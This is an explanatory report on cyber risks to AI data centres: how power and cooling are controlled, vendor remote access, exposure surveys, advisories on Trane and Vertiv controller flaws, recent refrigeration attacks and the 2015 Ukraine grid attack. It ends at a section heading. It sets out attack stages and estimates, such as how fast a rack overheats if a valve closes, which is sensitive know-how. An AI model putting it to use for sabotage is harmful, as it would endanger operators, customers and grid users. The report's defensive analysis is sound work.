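# Cyber risks to AI data centres as critical infrastructure: vendor access, control systems and the power grid

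## How an AI data centre is powered, controlled and attacked

An AI data centre is a building or campus that houses the servers on which companies train and run artificial intelligence models, along with the electrical and cooling plant those servers need. The plant runs on operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment such as chillers, breakers and generators. Outside suppliers maintain much of this equipment, often through vendor remote access, a connection that lets them monitor, service or change it remotely. An attacker who broke into that connection, or into the operator's office network, might then reach the controls. From there they could perhaps stop the computing, damage the plant or, at a big enough site, disturb the regional electricity grid.

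*Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a study for an association of grid engineers called the Energy Systems Integration Group, puts the large users now driving growth in electricity demand at 500 megawatts (MW) to 1.5 gigawatts (GW) per site. A typical nuclear reactor supplies about 1 GW. Data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments. That was about 1.7 per cent of the 28,600 TWh consumed worldwide that year, a total given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027* (2026). The IEA now expects data centre use to reach 1,000 TWh by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The share is already much higher in the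 United States, where *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates it at 4.7 per cent for 2024 and projects 11.8 per cent for 2030, within a range of 9.5 to 15.3 per cent.

Governments call systems critical infrastructure if their failure would endanger public safety, the economy or national security. Legal designations differ between countries, but the case for including data centres is much the same everywhere, because banks, hospitals, utilities and ministries all run on them. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a think-tank report, counts more than 440 uses of AI in the American public sector where the output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect citizens or national security. Data centres have also been military targets. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck three Amazon Web Services sites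 in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, in what the think tank describes as the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of AI work.

### From the transmission line to the chip

A large site draws its power from the bulk power system, the large generators and high-voltage lines that supply a region. The utility's network meets the customer's at the point of interconnection, usually a substation at the edge of the campus. Transformers there lower the voltage, and circuit breakers, which are switches that can interrupt a short circuit, can cut the site off. Protective relays control these breakers. A modern relay is a small computer that measures voltage, current and frequency many times a second and signals a breaker to open when a reading goes outside the limits an engineer has set.

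In the conventional layout that Meier and colleagues describe, transformers lower the supply to between 11 and 15 kilovolts, and it travels around the buildings at that voltage. Standby generators connect at the same point. Switchgear, the cabinets of breakers that route power, connects the server halls to either the grid or the generators. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that repeats one control program, commonly manages the changeover. Another set of transformers then lowers the voltage to around 400 volts.

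Power then passes through the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), battery-backed equipment that keeps servers running when grid power fails or its voltage sags. The common type uses a rectifier to convert incoming alternating current (AC) to direct current (DC), which also charges the battery, and then converts the DC back to AC. Some operators leave the UPS in a bypass mode that saves energy by skipping both conversions. Computing equipment draws constant power, so the current rises when the voltage falls. Once the current reaches the rectifier's limit, the rectifier shuts down and the battery takes over. This keeps the servers running but abruptly removes their demand from the grid.

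According to Meier and colleagues, backup batteries commonly last one or two minutes at the largest sites, about five at cloud and shared facilities, and ten to fifteen at sites whose customers are financial firms. If the grid has not recovered by then, the generators take over. They usually have a minimum running time of 20 to 30 minutes, so the site cannot switch straight back to the grid. Centres that mainly train AI models often have no UPS for their servers, because the batteries would cost more than the progress lost in a power cut. The training program saves its state at intervals (checkpointing) and resumes from the last saved copy after the power cut.

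At the rack, a power supply unit turns the AC into DC at about 50 volts, a second converter lowers that to around 12, and regulators beside the processor lower it to roughly 1 volt (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026, *From Grid to Chip*). *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives losses of 2 to 3 per cent in distribution around the site, 2 to 4 in the UPS, 4 to 6 in the rack power supply and 8 to 12 in the regulators. Compounded, these losses leave about 77 to 85 per cent of the power on this path for the chips.

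Data centre power designs are changing to limit the current they must carry. Song and colleagues point out that a rack drawing 1 MW at 48 volts needs about 20,000 amperes. The chip designer Nvidia therefore proposes distributing power as 800-volt DC, in some versions from solid-state transformers, which do a transformer's job with fast electronic switches. Unlike ordinary transformers, these can actively regulate power and smooth out swings in demand, but they also depend on software, which gives an intruder another target to reprogram.

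### From the chip to the outside air

Nearly all the electricity that reaches the chips turns into heat. In a liquid-cooled rack, coolant runs through metal plates on the processors and carries the heat to a coolant distribution unit, a cabinet of pumps and heat exchangers that passes it to the building's own water circuit. Chillers, which are large refrigeration machines, cool that water, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. In air-cooled halls, fans carry the heat away from the processors instead. Cooling can take 10 to 20 per cent of a site's power, according to a figure Song and colleagues cite. Cooling a medium-sized data centre also takes about 110 million US gallons (some 416 million litres) of water a year, according to the American Security Project, so it depends on the local waterworks and its controllers too.

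Heat moves much more slowly than current. Song and colleagues warn that AI workloads fluctuate faster than cooling loops can follow, especially where job-scheduling software runs independently of the cooling controls. When a chiller stops, the water already in the pipes keeps absorbing heat, which gives operators some time to respond. That time depends on the density of the racks and can be very short in the densest ones. Processors slow down or switch off when they get too hot, so a cooling failure would normally disrupt computing before it ruined hardware.

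Two layers of software sit above the individual controllers. The building management system (BMS) uses software and controllers to run a building's cooling, ventilation and related plant. Data centre infrastructure management (DCIM) software gathers readings from the power and cooling equipment and sometimes controls it. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) lists uses of DCIM software that include finding racks with room for more AI hardware, predicting how a new workload will affect power use, and budgeting power for servers automatically. It is worth checking whether a site's DCIM software can control equipment, because an intruder could then operate the plant rather than only learn its layout.

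Contracts vary, but the usual division of labour looks like this.

| Stage | Controller | Who usually maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| Substation | Protective relays, communications gateway | The utility on its side, the site's high-voltage contractor on the other |
| Switchgear | Relays and a PLC for changing source | The switchgear manufacturer or an electrical contractor |
| Standby generators | Engine and synchronising controllers | The generator dealer |
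| UPS | Built-in controller with a network card | The UPS manufacturer's service arm |
| Servers and their power supplies | Power supply firmware, management chip on the server board | The operator's or tenant's IT staff, with updates from the server maker |
| Coolant distribution units | Pump and valve controller | The cooling manufacturer |
| Chillers, towers, ventilation | Machine controllers under the BMS | The chiller manufacturer, and a controls contractor for the BMS |

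Half a dozen outside firms may have an ongoing reason to connect to one campus, and the same firms often serve other campuses. The American Security Project observes that power distribution units, cooling controllers, building management systems and fire-suppression controls come from a small set of vendors with opaque supply chains. A break-in at one service company could therefore give attackers a path into many sites. Some controllers are also connected directly to the internet, so attackers can reach them without going through a service company.

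### Two networks, and why they meet

The enterprise network carries email, business software and staff accounts, while the control network carries commands and readings for operational technology, such as relays and chillers. Enterprise computers last a few years, the IT department patches them routinely, and the usual concern is data theft. A relay or a chiller may stay in service for twenty years, updating it may require a shutdown that operators are reluctant to schedule, and keeping it running is the top priority. Good practice is segmentation, which means dividing networks so that an intruder in one part cannot freely reach another. A firewall and a buffer zone separate the enterprise and control networks, and traffic crosses only through a few supervised servers.

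Commercial needs keep opening connections through that barrier. Facility managers want temperatures and alarms on their office screens. A colocation business, which rents space for other firms' servers, typically bills tenants for the electricity they use, so its meters have to feed the accounting system. Service contracts promise that the manufacturer will detect a failing battery or compressor remotely. Many grid operators pay or oblige large users to cut demand on request, and the request also has to arrive over a network. Simonovich and Beato point out in *Why data centres are reshaping resilience and cybersecurity for critical infrastructure* that some part of a data centre must face outside networks for it to sell any service. Simonovich works for Siemens Energy, which sells security services, but the point holds regardless. The two also note that protections tend to erode. For instance,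 a firewall rule opened for a single repair can stay in place for years afterwards.

Equipment inside the control network often has little protection of its own. Controllers exchange messages in agreed formats, or protocols, many of which are old. Modbus dates from 1979 and still links meters, generators and cooling units. A basic Modbus message identifies a device, an operation and the data to read or write, but has no field for verifying the sender's identity. The device carries out any well-formed command from any machine that can reach it. The usual forms of BACnet, common in building controls since the 1990s, and DNP3, which utilities use, also rely on a private cable in a locked building for protection. Secure versions of all three now exist, but both ends have to support them, and few maintenance budgets cover replacing a controller that works. Krejsa, in *Securing the Race for AI,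 Powering the Race for the Future*, similarly describes the American grid as a jumble of digital tools on an analogue foundation that was not designed for modern connectivity.

This is why the boundary between the networks matters so much. An intruder who crosses it may not need to exploit a software flaw if they have a working knowledge of what each device does.

### What keeps a grid stable

Supply and demand on a grid must match from moment to moment, because the wires store almost nothing. The conventional generators on a connected grid all turn in step, at a speed that gives 60 hertz (Hz, cycles per second) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. If demand exceeds supply the machines slow and frequency falls. If demand suddenly drops away they speed up and it rises. How fast this begins depends on the energy stored in the spinning machines:

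rate of change of frequency = f₀ × ΔP ÷ (2 × H × S)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the imbalance, S the combined rating of the machines, and H their inertia constant, the number of seconds for which their stored energy could supply their full rated output. Suppose a 500 MW campus disconnects at once, H is 4 seconds, and S roughly equals peak demand. On the Eastern Interconnection, the grid of the eastern United States and Canada, where Song and colleagues put peak demand at 621 GW, frequency would start to rise by about 0.006 Hz per second. On the island of Ireland, where the peak is 7.1 GW, it would start to rise by 0.44 Hz per second, some seventy times as fast. Real inertia changes by the hour, so these figures are only orders of magnitude, but they suggest that how much load is dangerous to lose depends heavily on the grid.

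Reserve generators and batteries correct small imbalances between supply and demand. If frequency falls too far, automatic load-shedding schemes cut off blocks of customers to keep the rest supplied. Losing a modest amount of demand is harmless, but losing too much can raise frequency so far that generators automatically disconnect to protect themselves. *Reliability Impacts of Large Loads* (Shamseldein, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could turn a surplus of power into a shortage and start a cascade of failures.

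Frequency is practically the same across a connected grid, but voltage varies by location. Voltage depends on the strength of nearby lines and generators and on reactive power, the part of an alternating current that sustains electric and magnetic fields without doing net work. Reactive power travels poorly over long distances. A short circuit on a line, called a fault, lowers the voltage around it for a fraction of a second until relays isolate the line. Staying connected through such a disturbance is called ride-through. Most data centre equipment follows a voltage tolerance curve from the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade body. The curve protects computers, and Meier and colleagues stress that it does not aim to keep a site connected to the grid. Data centre operators and vendors also tend to keep exact specifications confidential, so grid operators have to guess the voltage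 at which a given campus will disconnect.

Ordinary electricity demand is so mixed that a voltage dip does not affect all of it in the same way. A dip that stops one factory's motors does not stop the kettles on the next street. Shamseldein and colleagues point out that data centres with similar equipment, control philosophies or protection settings may all respond to a dip in the same way, over a wide area. This is primarily a concern about accidents, but it also applies to attacks, because anyone able to change a setting that many sites share would not have to defeat each site separately.

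### Four stages of an attack

An attack that begins at a keyboard and ends in a chiller or on the grid has to get through four stages.

The first stage of an attack is entry, in which the attacker gains access to an important computer through a stolen password, a deceptive email, an unpatched internet-facing device or a supplier's compromised laptop. The attacker then crosses to the control network through any link it shares with the entry point. Vendor remote access is a particular risk because the connection may already end inside the control network, making entry and crossing a single step. The third stage is physical action, such as opening a breaker, stopping a pump or changing the limits in a relay. This requires knowledge of the particular plant, and simple mechanical safeguards such as pressure-relief valves work regardless of what commands a computer sends. The last stage is the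 effect on computing or the grid, which depends on how much spare equipment the site has and how much reserve the grid holds.

Most known intrusions have stopped well short of causing physical damage. The American Security Project recounts that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, spent ten months inside the small municipal electricity and water utility of Littleton, Massachusetts, but no outage followed. American officials concluded in 2024 that the group had kept access to communications, energy, transport and water networks for at least five years, aiming to disrupt them in a conflict over Taiwan. This is strong evidence of both the group's access and its intent. The American Security Project also describes the group as targeting operational technology, so it evidently means to cross to the control network. There is much weaker evidence that it could then make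 the equipment do real damage.

In November 2023, a group acting for Iran's Revolutionary Guard reached a programmable logic controller at the municipal water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, defaced its screen and forced staff to run the system by hand. The controller was on the open internet, so the attackers had no boundary to cross. Manual operation kept the effect small, but staff at a large AI campus would have far more equipment to run by hand and less time to do it.

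### Who would attack, and what they would gain

Criminals want money, and most can get it by attacking only the enterprise network. They can use ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, without understanding the cooling equipment. Lee says that Bender, a German supplier of power equipment to data centres, suffered a ransomware attack in 2024 that affected a data centre's power and operations, but the only specific loss Lee describes is of customer, financial and banking data. Criminals would have more leverage if they threatened the cooling of a site full of expensive processors, and this is the most likely reason for them to learn about control systems.

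States have wider aims, including espionage, sabotage and preparation for war. Spies who want to steal a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) need to avoid detection and gain nothing from a blackout. Sabotage might slow a rival's AI programme. Preparation for war has elements of both, since the intruder stays hidden for years and then attacks once. Krejsa argues that the grid is the chokepoint in the AI race because computing power depends on electricity, and that Beijing will probably accept more risk to attack it. This is a forecast, though it is based on past intrusions.

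Insiders include staff, contractors and visiting vendor technicians, and their motives include grievance, bribery and coercion. They may start at the third stage because they already have a badge and a login. According to the American Security Project, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grid, rated the insider threat highest of all the threats it considered in a January 2026 assessment. That rating covers the bulk power system, and nobody has produced an equivalent for data centres.

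Attack by a paying tenant is a risk particular to this kind of site. A customer who rents thousands of processors controls how hard they work, and so how much power they draw, without needing access to the operator's control network. A tenant might want to harm the landlord or another tenant, or a state might rent capacity under a false name to disturb the grid. The American Security Project says that coordinated attackers could schedule workloads to swing demand by more than 100 MW at one facility. Ordinary AI training does cause swings of that size, but there is no publicly known case of anyone using them deliberately as a weapon.

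The three possible harms differ in who bears them and how long they last. Lost computing falls on the operator and its customers, and it can be expensive even when brief. Lee cites a five-hour outage at Amazon Web Services in 2021, caused by a fault in network devices, that cost the company $34 million in revenue. A training run loses the work done since its last checkpoint, plus the time it takes to restart. Damaged equipment takes longer to put right because replacements are scarce. Song and colleagues, drawing on IEA data, report that average delivery times for large transformers and power cables roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024.

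A grid disturbance harms people who have no connection with the data centre, and it can happen while every server keeps running. Henry's *Large Load Risk* reports that after a line fault on 22 July 2026, numerous data centres in Northern Virginia switched to backup power, and the loss of roughly 3,000 MW of demand raised grid frequency sharply. An intruder who wanted to cause the same effect would target the relays, UPS settings and transfer controls, and could leave the computing systems alone.

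## Exposed cooling and power controls in data centres

Nobody publishes a full count of the controllers in data centres, and most estimates of how many an intruder could reach come from companies that sell protection for them. The most detailed recent estimate is in Claroty's *State of CPS Security*, which covers 750,805 devices at what the company calls some of the world's biggest data centres. Claroty, a New York firm, sells products that monitor industrial equipment and manage remote access to it. CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, which are computers that act on physical equipment, and the term overlaps heavily with OT.

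### How many controls are within reach

About half the devices in the survey are ordinary computers, network gear and small connected sensors. Claroty classes another 191,110 as OT and 174,577 as data centre infrastructure, which includes power distribution, UPS units, cooling and fire protection. Only 993 of the data centre infrastructure devices face the internet directly, or 0.6 per cent (Claroty's report gives 0.4).

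Claroty's main finding is that 32,157 infrastructure devices, or 18 per cent, are "one hop" from a risky connection to the internet. For example, a chiller controller with no route to the internet is one hop from an outbound connection if it sends its readings to a server that regularly contacts a cloud service outside the building. An intruder would have to take over the server first, but could then send messages to the controller from a machine it already exchanges data with.

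The wording of this test varies. In Claroty's summary the neighbouring machine makes "risky outbound connections", while in the body of the report it is "internet-exposed". The July press release, Claroty's *Data Shows That 1 in 5 Data Center Assets Are "One Hop" Away* (2026), also counts the few devices that are directly exposed. The first two wordings describe different levels of risk, because a server that only makes outgoing connections through a firewall is much harder to break into than one that accepts connections from anyone. Claroty does not publish its criteria for a risky connection. Its count also leaves out devices two or more hops away, which an intruder on a poorly divided network could reach almost as easily. The 18 per cent figure could therefore overstate or understate the real danger.

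| Equipment | Devices counted | Directly on the internet | One hop away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distribution units | 6,486 | 14 | 2,668 (41.1%) |
| Cooling and ventilation | 3,695 | 1 | 1,204 (32.6%) |
| Power monitoring | 29,954 | 0 | 5,833 (19.5%) |
| BMS | 39,335 | 266 | 5,410 (13.8%) |
| All infrastructure | 174,577 | 993 | 32,157 (18.4%) |

Power distribution units have the highest share. They feed electricity to individual racks, so someone who controlled one could switch its racks off and on. Cooling comes next, at just under a third (32 per cent in Claroty's summary, 33 in its table). The BMS has a lower share, but one BMS may control dozens of cooling machines, so each BMS an attacker can reach matters more. No power monitoring devices face the internet directly, but a fifth are one hop away from it, probably because meters have to supply readings for energy reports and tenants'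 bills.

Few of these devices could resist an attacker who reached them from another system. Claroty found that 88 per cent of BMS devices communicate over insecure protocols, chiefly BACnet. So do 86 per cent of UPS units and 82 per cent of power monitoring systems, mostly over Modbus. Insecure protocols are normal in the industry, so their use is little evidence that an operator is careless. Firmware, the software built into a device, was out of date on 40 per cent of BMS devices and 59 per cent of power monitoring systems.

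Flaws that attackers have already used somewhere are much rarer. Claroty found them on 800 BMS devices, about 1 per cent, and on 101 of 16,057 UPS units. They were more common on general industrial controllers such as PLCs, at 11,498 out of 81,420, or 14 per cent. Claroty's figures do not show how many BMS devices are both one hop away and open to commands from anyone, because its 14 per cent and 88 per cent figures for BMS devices are based on different totals, 39,335 and 66,395. Claroty does not explain the difference.

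Claroty gives no number of sites or operators, so a few badly set up campuses could account for much of the total. It also has a commercial interest in alarming results. Most importantly, an exposed device has not necessarily been compromised, and Claroty does not report that anyone broke into the devices it counted. Operators could take some comfort from the survey, since more than 99 per cent of the infrastructure had no direct connection to the internet.

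The survey does not count DCIM software separately. In January 2022, the security company Cyble reported finding more than 20,000 data centre management products reachable from the internet, including DCIM software, cooling controllers and UPS interfaces, some still using factory passwords. An external scan like Cyble's cannot easily distinguish a major data centre from a shop's server cupboard, so the figure is a poor guide to exposure at large AI sites. It does confirm that some owners leave such software open to anyone.

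### Flaws in cooling controllers and UPS cards

A proper login limits what an intruder can do after reaching a controller, but flaws in the controller can undermine that protection. In March 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the American government's civilian cyber defence agency, published an advisory on five flaws in building controllers from Trane, a large maker of chillers. According to CISA's *Trane Tracer SC, Tracer SC+, and Tracer Concierge* (2026), the most serious could let an attacker bypass the login and take complete control of the device. Two others could let someone without an account crash the controller or read information from it, and the remaining two involved fixed secrets that Trane built into the product.

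The Claroty researchers who discovered the flaws wrote that an intruder could use the information leak to map the building's control network and interact with the equipment attached to the controller, according to the trade site Facilities Dive. Trane fixed three of the flaws with a new software version. It dealt with one of the built-in secrets by changing its cloud service, and with the other through controls explained to customers. CISA knew of no attacks that used any of the flaws. The controllers are also used outside data centres, and CISA's advisory lists manufacturing as the sector concerned.

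Claroty also examined the network cards that connect UPS units made by Vertiv, a supplier of data centre power equipment, to management software. CISA's May 2025 advisory, *Vertiv Liebert RDU101 and UNITY*, covers two flaws that let an attacker skip the login or run their own code on the card. Both scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, against 8.1 for the Trane login flaw, which CISA considered harder to exploit. Vertiv issued updates for both, and CISA again knew of no attacks. Claroty's *New Research Reveals Vulnerabilities in Data Center Equipment* (2026) announced the detailed findings on Trane and Vertiv in June 2026, after the manufacturers had released fixes.

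An intruder on one of the Vertiv cards could order the UPS to cut power to everything it supplies, and the researchers say that this one weakness could affect an entire facility. That is plausible for a small site that depends on a single UPS. A large site has many, usually with spares, so the intruder would have to reach a good number of them. If all the cards had the same flaw, this would take more time but little extra skill. Where an AI training hall has no UPS for its servers, the attack would not cut their power, although the hall's pumps and control computers may still depend on a UPS.

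Another security company, Armis (2022), had already disclosed similar flaws in March 2022. It named them TLStorm, and they affected APC Smart-UPS units, a Schneider Electric product. Armis had told the manufacturer the previous October, according to the technology news site TechTarget, and its researchers had remotely made a unit go up in smoke in the laboratory. That experiment caused physical damage, whereas the Trane and Vertiv work established only that an attacker could control the device. However, Smart-UPS units are mostly small models for server rooms and cabinets, so burning one does not show that an attacker could wreck the power supply of a campus. Armis said that Schneider Electric had issued patches and that neither company knew of any exploitation.

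A patch helps only once someone installs it, and a case in commercial refrigeration shows the consequences of delay. Help Net Security's *Hackers abuse refrigeration controllers to send spam and route proxy traffic* (2026) describes supermarket and cold-store controllers that criminals had apparently hijacked to send junk email and relay other people's traffic. SecurityScorecard, the firm that traced the activity in November, thinks the attackers most likely used a login flaw that CISA had publicised in February, though its overall confidence is low to medium. The attackers evidently wanted only the use of small, unmonitored computers and had no interest in the freezers.

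### How outside access accumulates

Connections for outside service tend to build up over the life of a site. The chiller manufacturer may install its own gateway, while the controls contractor reaches the BMS through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel into a private network. The UPS manufacturer and the generator dealer may each add another tool. Each connection makes sense when the equipment is installed, but removing it later means finding out who still needs it. A mistake could leave the site without support during a breakdown, so old connections tend to stay.

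Many of these links are permanent, because remote fault-finding needs continuous readings. In a brochure for data centre customers, Trane (2026) offers a cloud connection for cooling equipment and promises to encrypt all communication. Encryption stops outsiders from reading or altering the traffic in transit, but it doesn't stop someone from logging in with a technician's stolen password. If the link never closes, an intruder with that password can use it at any time.

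Shared accounts are also convenient, because a contractor may send a different technician each time and they can all use one login. Jacobs reports in *Copeland refrigeration controllers hit by critical flaws threatening supermarkets and cold storage* that the refrigeration company Copeland had an administrator account for contractors with a password that changed daily in a predictable way, so anyone who knew the pattern could work it out. Copeland's vice president of software said customers had asked for repeatable passwords, and the company has since dropped them. With a shared login, the operator also cannot tell from the records which person made a change.

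Responsibility for these systems can be divided. CISA's *Mitigating Attacks Against Uninterruptible Power Supply Devices* (2022) notes that different groups may be responsible for a UPS within one organisation, including the IT department, building operations and outside monitoring contractors. A colocation site adds a division between landlord and tenant. The landlord might own the chillers and the tenant the coolant distribution units beside its racks, while a contractor holds the passwords for both. When a security update comes out, each may assume that someone else will install it. CISA's earlier advisory, *Trane Tracer*, includes Trane's recommendation that customers make someone responsible for updates and avoid sharing credentials.

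A supplier's own security matters more the more customers it has. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* describes one contractor, Salute, as providing services to 80 per cent of data centre operators worldwide. This does not mean that Salute can remotely operate their cooling, and there is no suggestion that anyone has breached it.

In February 2023, the security firm Resecurity and Bloomberg News reported that hackers had stolen email addresses and passwords for the customer support websites of two large Asian data centre operators, GDS in Shanghai and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres in Singapore. The logins belonged to about 2,000 customers, and the hackers had offered them for sale that January. GDS acknowledged a breach of a support website in 2021, while ST Telemedia said it had found no evidence of a breach at its portal. Both companies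 said the stolen logins did not put any customer's computing systems or data at risk.

Such portals can still be valuable to an attacker because customers use them to request work and arrange visits. A false request might get an impostor into the building or persuade on-site staff to work on equipment. Outsiders stole GDS and ST Telemedia logins in bulk, but there is no public evidence that anyone used them to reach cooling or power controls, and it remains unclear what an attacker could do to those systems with such access.

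### What attackers have done so far

No public report found up to early December 2026 confirms that an intruder has taken control of a data centre's cooling or power equipment. The published details of the 2024 ransomware attack on the supplier Bender concern stolen data rather than control of equipment. The strongest related evidence is CISA's UPS notice of March 2022, in which CISA and the Department of Energy said they knew of attackers getting into internet-connected UPS units, often with the factory username and password. The notice concerned UPS units in general and did not identify a data centre among the victims.

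In April 2026 the threat intelligence firm Vecert said in a social media post that Killnet, a Russian hacktivist group, had attacked a French data centre named STOR and the power equipment supplier Alpha Technologies, and that the attackers claimed access to 120,000 UPS units on 6,000 networks. Claroty's survey treats this as a significant breach, but its only source is Vecert's post, and no independent confirmation has turned up. The images with the claim show operator screens that list the status and location of equipment. Even if they are genuine, they prove only that someone could view the equipment, not that they could operate it.

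Other accounts are easy to mistake for real incidents. *When Cyber Meets Concrete*, by BRG, a consultancy that advises on insurance claims, describes a "case study-style scenario" in which an attacker tricks a cooling contractor's technician by email and uses the stolen login to enter a BMS over the contractor's VPN. Several technicians share the account, which requires no second proof of identity. The attacker tampers with the alarms, gradually reduces the cooling in one hall and hides the true temperatures from the staff. Servers begin shutting down within forty minutes, and customers lose service for about three hours. The scenario illustrates how these weaknesses could combine but is not evidence that they have. TechRadar's *A single cyber incident can lead to physical disruption* has a headline about hackers targeting data centre equipment, but the article describes only the Trane and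 Vertiv research.

Even so, the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has happened. Operators have little reason to publicise one, many controllers keep poor logs, and a sabotaged chiller can look just like a broken one. In Poland, an attack on a heating plant's controls was at first mistaken for a contractor's error, and CERT Polska, the national response team, spent more than three months on the investigation behind its *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. By contrast, the drone and missile strikes on data centres in Ukraine, Russia and the Gulf that Stokel-Walker (2026) describes in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів* were obvious.

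The closest real precedents for an attack on data centre cooling hit refrigeration for food and blood supplies. Around 11 October 2026, attackers took over refrigeration controls at French supermarkets overnight and set them to heat their contents. Business Standard's *Cyberattacks, tech outages in 2026* (2026) counts about 700 affected shops, and Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks* (2026) reports that the attackers programmed temperatures as high as 50 °C. Help Net Security's *US agencies warn attackers are targeting refrigeration systems that protect food* (2026) says a second wave reached shops in Belgium, Luxembourg and Sweden three weeks later, followed by reports from four more countries. France has blamed Iran for the attacks on its supermarkets, and Iran denies it.

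An earlier round of attacks may have taken place in the United States. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Cyber Threats to Refrigeration Systems* cites a Reuters report that the Defense Department was treating freezer failures at military shops in August as suspected hacking. Reuters identified at least six affected shops but could not establish whether investigators had found the cause. On 5 November CISA and four other American agencies warned that attackers could make refrigeration units heat continuously and hide the current temperature from staff. The agencies named the healthcare, chemical, food and transport sectors but not data centres, although a CISA official said that every organisation that depends on refrigeration should assume it could be a target.

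How much of this applies to data centres depends on how the attackers got in. Many of the supermarket controllers were open to the internet. By 5 November the number of exposed units of the affected types had fallen by 53 per cent, according to scans by the company Censys reported in Infosecurity Magazine. Owners and suppliers had probably disconnected them. Only one of the 3,695 cooling devices in Claroty's survey was directly exposed, so the same approach would fail at most large data centres. The French blood service is a closer parallel, because data centres rely on cooling suppliers in much the same way. Cold rooms at three of its blood banks warmed up after attackers compromised a supplier of its refrigeration equipment.

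Ta Nea's *Μυστική επιχείρηση για την προστασία δεκάδων ψυκτικών συστημάτων μετά την κυβερνοεπίθεση* (2026), which draws on BBC reporting, says that researchers found a serious flaw in another make of refrigeration controller in late October. Government agencies in Britain quietly alerted businesses, which gave them time to prepare. Staff at one large chain disconnected hundreds of devices a day for a week, and employees then checked temperatures by hand. The manufacturer, Resource Data Management, began issuing fixes and said it had seen no malicious activity. Hand checks work for frozen food because it warms over hours, but the densest AI racks would allow far less time.

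### How long a rack lasts without cooling

If a liquid-cooled rack keeps running but can no longer pass its heat to the building, the coolant warms at a rate that simple arithmetic can estimate:

time = m × c × ΔT ÷ P

Here m is the mass of coolant, c its specific heat (the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree), ΔT the temperature rise the equipment can tolerate, and P the heat the rack produces. If a 130 kW rack has 50 kg of coolant with a specific heat of 3.9 kJ per kilogram per degree, and the equipment can tolerate a rise of 20 degrees, the coolant can absorb 50 × 3.9 × 20 = 3,900 kJ. The rack produces 130 kJ per second, so it generates that much heat in 30 seconds.

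These figures are illustrative and assume that the pumps in the rack's own circuit keep running and that all the heat goes into the liquid. The metal in the rack would also absorb a little heat, which would add some seconds. If the pumps stopped as well, the liquid would no longer spread the heat, and the small amount of liquid next to each processor would warm much faster than the average.

The building's own water gives operators more time, provided it still circulates. If each rack's share is 1,000 kg and the water can warm by 10 degrees, it can absorb about 42,000 kJ, at roughly 4.2 kJ per kilogram per degree. That adds a little over five minutes. A storage tank holding 10,000 kg of chilled water per rack would add nearly an hour.

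How long staff have to respond depends on which machine an intruder stops. If the chillers stop while every pump runs, the whole volume of water is still available for cooling, and staff may be able to restart a chiller by hand. If a valve closes between the rack's circuit and the building's, the rack again has only 30 seconds, however large the tank is. An intruder who wanted a fast failure would therefore need to know how a site's water circuits connect, and would probably have to reach the pumps or coolant distribution units as well as the chillers.

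A 20-degree rise in thirty seconds would not necessarily ruin the processors, because they slow themselves down as they overheat, which is known as throttling. If the rack in the example dropped to half power as soon as its cooling failed, the same rise would take a minute, and at a tenth of full power it would take five minutes. Throttling and the automatic shutdown that follows it are built into the chips and server boards, so an intruder cannot disable them from the BMS. To cause lasting heat damage, the intruder would probably have to defeat these protections too. Shutdown is the more likely result, though disks, network switches and power supplies may tolerate heat less well than processors do.

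On 30 August 2023, lightning caused a voltage sag that stopped the chillers at several Microsoft data centres in Australia, according to *Data Centre Operations* by the industrial security company Dragos. Some storage and computing equipment had to be shut down to prevent damage. The main outage lasted almost 12 hours, and some services were still having trouble on 3 September. Bank of Queensland and the airline Jetstar were among the customers affected. The cooling was lost within moments, and nearly all the disruption came from the time it took to restore services. An attacker who stopped the chillers could cause similar disruption, and at a very large site the sudden loss of demand would also disturb the grid.

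An outage that causes no physical damage can be hard to insure. BRG notes that a conventional property and business interruption policy pays only if there is physical damage, and that a three-hour outage like the one in its scenario would probably fall within the waiting period before cover begins. Cyber insurance might pay for a longer outage, but the insurer could restrict cover if the incident began with an outside supplier. An operator could therefore bear much of the loss if an attacker enters through a cooling contractor and the servers' built-in protections prevent damage.

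## Ukraine 2015: from the office network to the breakers

On 23 December 2015, hackers who had first broken into the office networks of three Ukrainian electricity distributors remotely opened circuit breakers and cut power to about 225,000 customers. It was the first publicly acknowledged power cut caused by hackers. No confirmed attack on a data centre has gone as far, so Ukraine is the clearest real example of how an intruder can get from an email to power equipment.

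Most of the detail comes from two accounts. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* reports the findings of a US government team that interviewed staff at six Ukrainian organisations but could not independently examine the technical evidence. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) also draws on malware samples and other technical data. SANS trains security specialists, and E-ISAC shares threat information among North American electricity companies. In 2021 the US government attributed the attack to Russian state hackers.

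The attacks on the three companies came within 30 minutes of each other. One of them, Kyivoblenergo, reported that 30 of its substations were offline for three hours from about 3:35 p.m. *When the Lights Went Out* (2016), a reconstruction by the consultancy Booz Allen, puts the blackout at six hours. SANS and E-ISAC count at least 27 substations across all three companies and suspect the true number is higher, which it must be if Kyivoblenergo's figure of 30 is right. They rate the outage as small by national standards because it affected few of Ukraine's electricity users and ended the same day.

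### From an email attachment to the control network

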